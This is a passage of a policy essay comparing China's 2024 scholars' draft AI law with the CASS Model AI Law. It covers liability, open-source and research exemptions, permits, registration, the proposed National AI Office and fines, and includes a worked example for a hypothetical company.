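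Wang and colleagues describe this presumption as applying to developers, but the text of Article 85 names only the provider. Applying it to providers alone is in tension with Cheng's argument in the Beihang articles that service providers often have little control over the technology and shouldn't carry all the liability. Article 90 deals with part of the problem by requiring the developer of a foundation model to sign a contract with those who build on it, covering permitted uses, risk handling and liability. The provider could then try to recover its losses from the developer, if it had enough bargaining power to get decent terms.

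Two further articles help where individual lawsuits would fail. Article 92 lets prosecutors and consumer organisations sue when a provider's violations affect many people. Article 89 lets victims claim punitive damages in serious cases where somebody knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing. An assessment that a company wrote and then ignored would be good evidence for such a claim. This strengthens the three-year archive requirement, though companies may respond by writing bland reports.

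Under Article 93, the authorities may reduce or waive a company's administrative penalties if it has set up a compliance system and "effectively" implemented it, cooperates with the investigation and corrects the violation. Developers and providers who admit guilt may also receive lighter criminal penalties. Zhang presents this leniency as a way to account for the burden of compliance. It also gives companies a reason to set up internal controls before anything goes wrong and to admit problems afterwards.

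Companies could seek leniency for compliance systems that exist mainly on paper. The outcome would depend largely on how regulators interpret "effectively", and a company that has just had a serious incident would struggle to argue that its controls were effective. A strict regulator could refuse leniency for that reason, while a lenient one could waive nearly any fine. Article 93 does not reduce the damages owed to victims, so the presumption of fault for critical AI would remain.

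### Open-source models, research and internal use

The largest gap is in Article 95, which would exempt free and open-source AI, scientific research, and personal and family use from the law, and leave military AI to separate rules. "Open source" here covers models that anyone can download and run. Ten days after the drafters launched their text, Shanghai AI Lab published a report on its open-source model InternLM2, according to AI Safety in China. Had the law been in force, a model like this would have needed no assessment under Article 42 if it was offered free of charge. The same would apply to a free model large enough to be critical AI, because Article 95 sets no upper limit.

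Han Xuzhi, the drafter who explains the exclusions in the Beihang articles, argues that the provider of an open model can't effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would harm an important part of the industry. Han is right about control after release, when the developer can't recall the copies. But before release the developer can still test the model, train it differently or withhold it. Han's argument is therefore a good reason not to make developers police every later user, but it does little to justify exempting them from the one assessment that comes before release.

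The EU AI Act's open-source exception is narrower. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), open-source release doesn't exempt high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it exempts other general-purpose models from only some of their duties. The scholars' draft could have set a similar limit by adding "except critical AI" to Article 95.

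Article 90 adds to the confusion. The provider of a foundation model shares liability if it knows, or should know, that somebody is using the model illegally and fails to act, but not if the model is open source. If Article 95 already puts open-source AI outside the law, this exception seems unnecessary. Article 95 may cover only models that are both free and open source, while Article 90 also protects open-source models that developers charge for. Or the drafters may have repeated the exemption as a precaution. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because Han mentions both exemptions together without making this distinction.

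A company that builds a paid service on a free model would probably still have duties, because its own service is not free. Zhang writes that those who build on a foundation model, open or not, should bear the legal responsibility. This approach works reasonably well for a bank's customer-service bot, but it doesn't address a criminal who downloads the model and runs it privately, because no company then controls how the model is used.

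Han distinguishes research from product development. Without this distinction, university laboratories would have to assess risks and meet data-quality duties for ordinary experiments. In Han's view, the law covers development if the product eventually reaches third parties or the public, and work that never becomes a product remains research.

This leaves it unclear how the draft would apply to AI that a company uses only internally. Suppose a developer trains a very capable model and lets its own engineers use it to write software. The developer offers no product, so Article 42 requires no assessment. The model has few users, which may keep it below the level for critical AI. Article 77 would require regular assessments, but the company could argue that the whole project is research, and Han's test would support that argument as long as the model stayed in-house. Such a model could still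 leak, or damage the company's systems and those connected to them.

The security measures in Article 41 and the incident reports in Article 43 would arguably apply inside the company too, because Article 2 covers the development and use of AI as well as its provision, and Han explicitly rejects the EU's focus on products that have reached the market. But the assessment in Article 42 would still be required only at release. The rules in force have much the same gap, since, as Han Kun notes, the generative AI measures don't apply to research or internal use that is not offered to the public. Requiring an assessment before a large model's first use, internal or external, would largely close this gap.

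### Criticism and the drafters' later views

Some Chinese scholars object in principle to regulating AI by risk. *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation", 2024) argues that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing them can mean letting harm happen. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("China's AI legislation: from preventing risk to seeking fit", 2026) argues that laws built around lists of risks overlook what systems can do. Both objections are relevant to Article 61 of the scholars' draft, which requires officials to grade AI by possible harm but gives them no method, though neither paper is aimed specifically at the draft. The second objection applies less to Article 77, which requires assessments to take account of a system's capabilities.

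Zhang's position on open source seems not to have changed. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on an article in *Science* that lists exemptions for open-source AI and research among the features of the Chinese system, and finds that the system has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. Zhang and Zhou Hui are two of the *Science* article's ten authors, according to the bibliography of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both have proposed such exemptions, so they are not neutral judges of how well the exemptions work.

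Zhang's view of a general law has shifted somewhat more. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) praises China's "small, fast and targeted" rules and suggests that good governance may depend less on a "unified grand design", though Zhang still expects these rules to lead to a more comprehensive law. The article also commends regulators for responding to observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and notes that the generative AI rules focus on services and leave room for model development. Article 77 and the foundation-model part of Article 50 do nearly the opposite, because they place duties on models before anyone has seen the harm. If lawmakers follow Zhang's more recent advice, these are probably the parts of the 2024 draft least likely to survive.

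## How the CASS Model AI Law differs on safety

The Model AI Law would require a company to get a permit before it began developing certain kinds of AI. The scholars' draft has no comparable requirement, and its heaviest duties start only after the authorities have designated a system as critical. The article numbers below come from DigiChina's English translation of version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, published in August 2023. Later versions keep the same basic system.

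### The negative list and its permits

Version 1.0 requires a permit for AI products and services on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest (Article 23). A national AI authority would take the lead in writing the list and would update it periodically. It would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if somebody attacked, altered, stole or misused it. This wording closely resembles the rule for grading data in China's Data Security Law. It suits data, which mostly causes harm when someone steals or corrupts it. But Article 23 doesn't mention the harm an AI system can cause when nobody has attacked or misused it, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis.

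The text gives no examples of what belongs on the list. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou, 2023), a DigiChina forum on version 1.0, collects the views of five specialists. Two of them, Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi, thought the balance between safety and innovation would depend on the list's contents. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. A very short one might not cover large models. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, described listed AI as "off-limits", which is too strong, because a company may develop it once it has a permit.

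To get a permit, the applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs procedures for data security and ethics review, technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and money (Article 25). The application must include evidence of the applicant's staff, resources and procedures, with summaries of technical logs and a safety assessment report (Article 26). The authority decides within 45 days of accepting the application, or 55 with an extension (Article 27).

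These conditions mostly describe a competent company. None of them sets a level of safety the model itself must reach, so the permit resembles a licence to run a business more than the approval of a new drug. Because the company needs the permit before development, its safety report may have to describe a model that doesn't exist yet. Article 29 partly makes up for this by requiring a new application whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could therefore be applying almost constantly.

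The citizenship rule concerns national security more than accidents, which shows how broadly the text uses *anquan*. A foreign company could not apply directly, but it could presumably set up a Chinese subsidiary headed by a Chinese citizen to do so.

### Registration and the duties of every company

A provider whose product isn't on the list must register it within 10 working days of offering it (Article 44). The provider states what the product does and which types of algorithm it uses, and attaches its own safety assessment. If the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a public registration number (Article 45). Because providers can register after release, the authority learns what is on the market but cannot use registration to stop a dangerous release.

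Even so, this register would be much wider than the one in the scholars' draft, which covers critical AI and anything other laws add (Article 53). The wider register would help officials find powerful systems, though less than it could, because the form doesn't include a model's size or compute. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer in the DigiChina forum, warned that companies could find it hard to reconcile a second set of rules with the filing and assessment rules China already has for some AI services.

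The CASS Model AI Law requires developers and providers to test AI before they put it "into use" or on the market (Article 33). Putting AI "into use" arguably includes using it inside the company, which the assessment in Article 42 of the scholars' draft does not cover. A developer that learns of an incident and traces it to a fault in development must tell all other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved (Article 34). Providers must also keep risk records for three years and carry out an audit at least every two years (Articles 38 and 46).

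The CASS Model AI Law makes human control a general principle in Article 4. Article 50 makes it a specific duty, but only for providers on the negative list, who must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs by itself. This is firmer than Article 56 of the scholars' draft, under which a company "may" interrupt critical AI in an emergency. But Article 50 doesn't require anyone to watch the system, and a person can't take over from a fast trading system in time unless they notice the problem first.

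### Outside supervision of foundation models

Article 43 applies to anyone who develops a foundation model, whether or not the model is on the list. The developer must manage the risks of the model and its data, set rules for companies that build on it, and cut off those that seriously break the law. It must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Most of this follows Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to large internet platforms. Qiheng Chen made a similar comparison in the forum, calling foundation model developers "gate-keepers" for the companies that use the models.

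The scholars' draft has no equivalent to the CASS law's outside body, which could examine a model while only the developer's staff were using it. But the developer sets up the body and presumably picks its members, and Article 43 gives them no right to see test results, delay a release or report to the authorities. A company that disliked scrutiny could appoint sympathetic members and rarely convene them. The article also has no size threshold, and version 1.0 doesn't define a foundation model or exempt research, so a university laboratory with a small model might need an outside body too.

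Version 1.0 has no provision on general AI or value alignment comparable to Article 77 of the scholars' draft. Jason Zhou still saw the articles on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts share some concerns about the most advanced AI. He seems right about the drafters' views, though Article 43 is as much about market power as about dangerous capabilities.

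### The National AI Office

The national authority would be a new National AI Office, with local AI authorities beneath it (Article 12). It would write rules, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). Under Article 54, it could summon a company whose work carried significant risks and order it to suspend any activity that might cause harm. The scholars' draft gives regulators no such express power. This is probably the biggest difference between the two texts on safety after the permits.

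Shi said a single office was meant to avoid "nine dragons governing the water", a Chinese expression for too many authorities in charge of one thing. The drafters of China's privacy law had the same worry, yet several departments still share its enforcement. In Shi's view, the law would have to give the new office explicit powers and limit those of existing bodies.

Version 1.0 lets the office investigate and fine, but unlike Article 65 of the scholars' draft, it doesn't spell out a right to copy records, inspect premises or seize equipment. Article 12 leaves the other departments with their present responsibilities, so the banking regulator and the new office could both claim authority over an AI lending system. Chen thought that lawmakers could draw the boundary between their powers only after deciding which AI harms existing laws don't cover.

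### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Version 1.1 came out on 7 September 2023, within a month of the first, and version 2.0 followed in April 2024. The group launched version 3.0 at a forum on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025), and the multilingual edition came out in June. No version 4.0 seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

CASS's experience with an earlier draft law is a good reason to keep revising the Model AI Law. Webster recalls that a CASS team drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

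Version 1.0 already separated permits from registration, though Akin presented this separation as a feature of version 2.0 that would avoid excessive compliance burdens. According to Wang and colleagues, version 2.0 added an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in safety. The tax benefits are sensible because a company pays for safety work that largely helps other people.

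The drafters also responded to a gap Chen had found in version 1.0, which treated open-source models like any others. Chen argued that researchers who publish models may lack the money for continuing compliance, and that open models put competitive pressure on dominant firms. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) includes rules on open source and intellectual property. Global Times mentions open-source communities and guidelines for companies. Zhou and colleagues explain in their summary that version 3.0 adds incentives. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal with clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models. MLex doesn't name the proposal, but it is very probably version 3.0, which was launched five days before the article appeared.

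None of these accounts mentions an exemption from permits or registration, so the newest version is probably still stricter on open models than the scholars' draft, which has an open-source exemption.

Version 3.0 also has a safe harbour for generative AI, which shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. MLex mentions this in relation to infringement claims, such as those over a chatbot reproducing somebody's story. The scholars' draft has a safe harbour for such cases too. Under Article 87, a provider that receives notice of an infringement must pass it on to the user and act promptly, or share liability for any further damage.

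A safe harbour like this matters little for safety if it covers only copyright or defamation. But Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as relevant where causation is uncertain or many parties are involved, which is also true of many accidents. If it covered physical injuries, it would weaken Article 66 of version 1.0, which makes developers and providers who breach their duties pay for the harm unless they prove they were not at fault. The scholars' draft reverses the burden of proof only for providers of critical AI.

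Version 3.0's protection of whistleblowers is a clearer gain. Version 1.0 let anyone report unlawful work on listed AI (Article 31) but did not protect employees from being dismissed for doing so. Engineers may be the only people who know that their company has skipped a test or is running a risky model internally. The scholars' draft requires the authorities to accept reports (Article 60) but, like version 1.0, does not protect the people who make them.

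### The two drafts applied to one company

McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, describe the two texts as competing drafts. They differ most in what a company must do before release and in how they treat open models:

| | Scholars' draft (March 2024) | Model AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Control before release | Company's own assessment (Article 42); permits only where other laws require them (49) | 1.0: permit for listed AI (24), company's own test for the rest (33); 2.0 and 3.0 keep permits and registration |
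| Class with extra duties | Critical AI, identified by the authorities (50, 62) | 1.0: AI on the negative list (23); 2.0 and 3.0 keep the list |
| General or frontier models | Large foundation models can be critical AI (50); alignment and reporting for general AI (77) | 1.0: outside supervision and a yearly report for all foundation models (43); nothing on general AI |
| Regulator | Existing departments with a coordination mechanism (58, 59) | 1.0: National AI Office (12); 2.0 adds an ethics committee |
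| Open source | Outside the law if free (95) | 1.0: no exemption; 2.0 adds guidelines and 3.0 incentives |
| Highest company fine | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover (82) | 1.0: RMB 50 million or 4% of turnover (61); 4% for working without a permit (63) |

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of RMB 2 billion releases a large closed model, which customers can use only through the company's service. It later publishes a second model free of charge with open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

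Under the scholars' draft, the company must assess the closed model before release and keep the report for three years. If the model counts as general AI, the company must also align it, assess it regularly and send the results to the authorities. It must register the model only if the authorities designate it as critical AI, and has 7 working days from the notice to do so. Article 50 sets no thresholds, so it is unclear whether the model would be designated. For a serious violation, the maximum fine could be RMB 100 million, which is 5% of the company's turnover, or RMB 50 million, because Article 82 doesn't say whether the higher or lower limit applies.

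The scholars' draft doesn't cover the open model, so no fine applies, even if the open model is more dangerous than the closed one. But the draft doesn't define "open source". If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps its code and training data secret, a regulator might decide that the model doesn't qualify and impose the same duties and fines as for the closed model.

Under version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, the company must first check whether the closed model is on the negative list. If it is, the company needs a permit before development and may wait 55 days for it. If it isn't, the company tests the model, releases it and registers it within 10 working days. Either way, the company needs an outside supervisory body if the model counts as a foundation model. Nobody has written the list, so here too we can't say whether the model would need a permit. The fine for working without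 a required permit could be 4% of turnover, or RMB 80 million. The highest fine for other serious violations is the same if the larger limit applies.

Version 1.0 treats the open model the same way, because anyone who offers AI to the public is a provider, commercially or not (Article 71). The company would have to register the model, or get a permit before development if the model was on the list, and a violation could again bring a fine of up to RMB 80 million. The company could not fully carry out some duties after release, because it could not withdraw a faulty model from people who had already downloaded it. The incentives in version 3.0 might lighten these duties. Zhou and colleagues' summary of that version gives no figures for fines, so the RMB 80 million figure holds only for version 1.0.

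These figures also assume that version 1.0 contains some numbering mistakes. Article 63 punishes violations of Article 32, which only lets people ask the authority for explanations, whereas the permit rule is in Article 24. Article 61 sets fines for breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on company duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, so the range is probably off by one. Read literally, Article 61 would set no fine for breaking the duty to test in Article 33.

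### Whether the Model AI Law is the more precautionary draft

Wang and colleagues contrast a centralised, precautionary Model AI Law with a flexible, tiered scholars' draft. "Centralised" is accurate, because only the CASS text creates a national office for AI. "Tiered" is less useful as a contrast, because both texts impose heavier duties on one class of AI than on the rest, and both let officials adjust the boundary as the technology changes. The CASS text's negative list may even be more flexible, since the authority can add any product to it, while Article 50 of the scholars' draft names the main types of critical AI.

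The Model Law's permits are precautionary, but its penalties are less so. Version 1.0 has a lower percentage limit on fines than the scholars' draft, and its Article 69 exempts a company from administrative punishment if the company's compliance system passes an evaluation. Article 93 of the scholars' draft leaves such leniency to the authorities' discretion. A company that passes the evaluation could therefore be treated more leniently under the Model Law, even though it is supposedly the stricter text.

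Later versions of the Model AI Law became more favourable to industry, with tax benefits, support for small companies, a safe harbour and incentives for open source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this change in version 2.0. But these measures mainly reduce costs and liability, and the law still requires permits.

The permits matter most for safety because a company must go to the regulator before it builds anything, whereas under the scholars' draft officials must find a powerful model themselves. This is an advantage of the CASS text, provided that the negative list includes large foundation models. If the list left them out, a closed model would need only the company's own tests, registration after release, and an outside board with no stated powers. The scholars' draft could then be the stricter of the two, because Article 77 would at least require the developer of a general model to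 keep assessing it and report the results.
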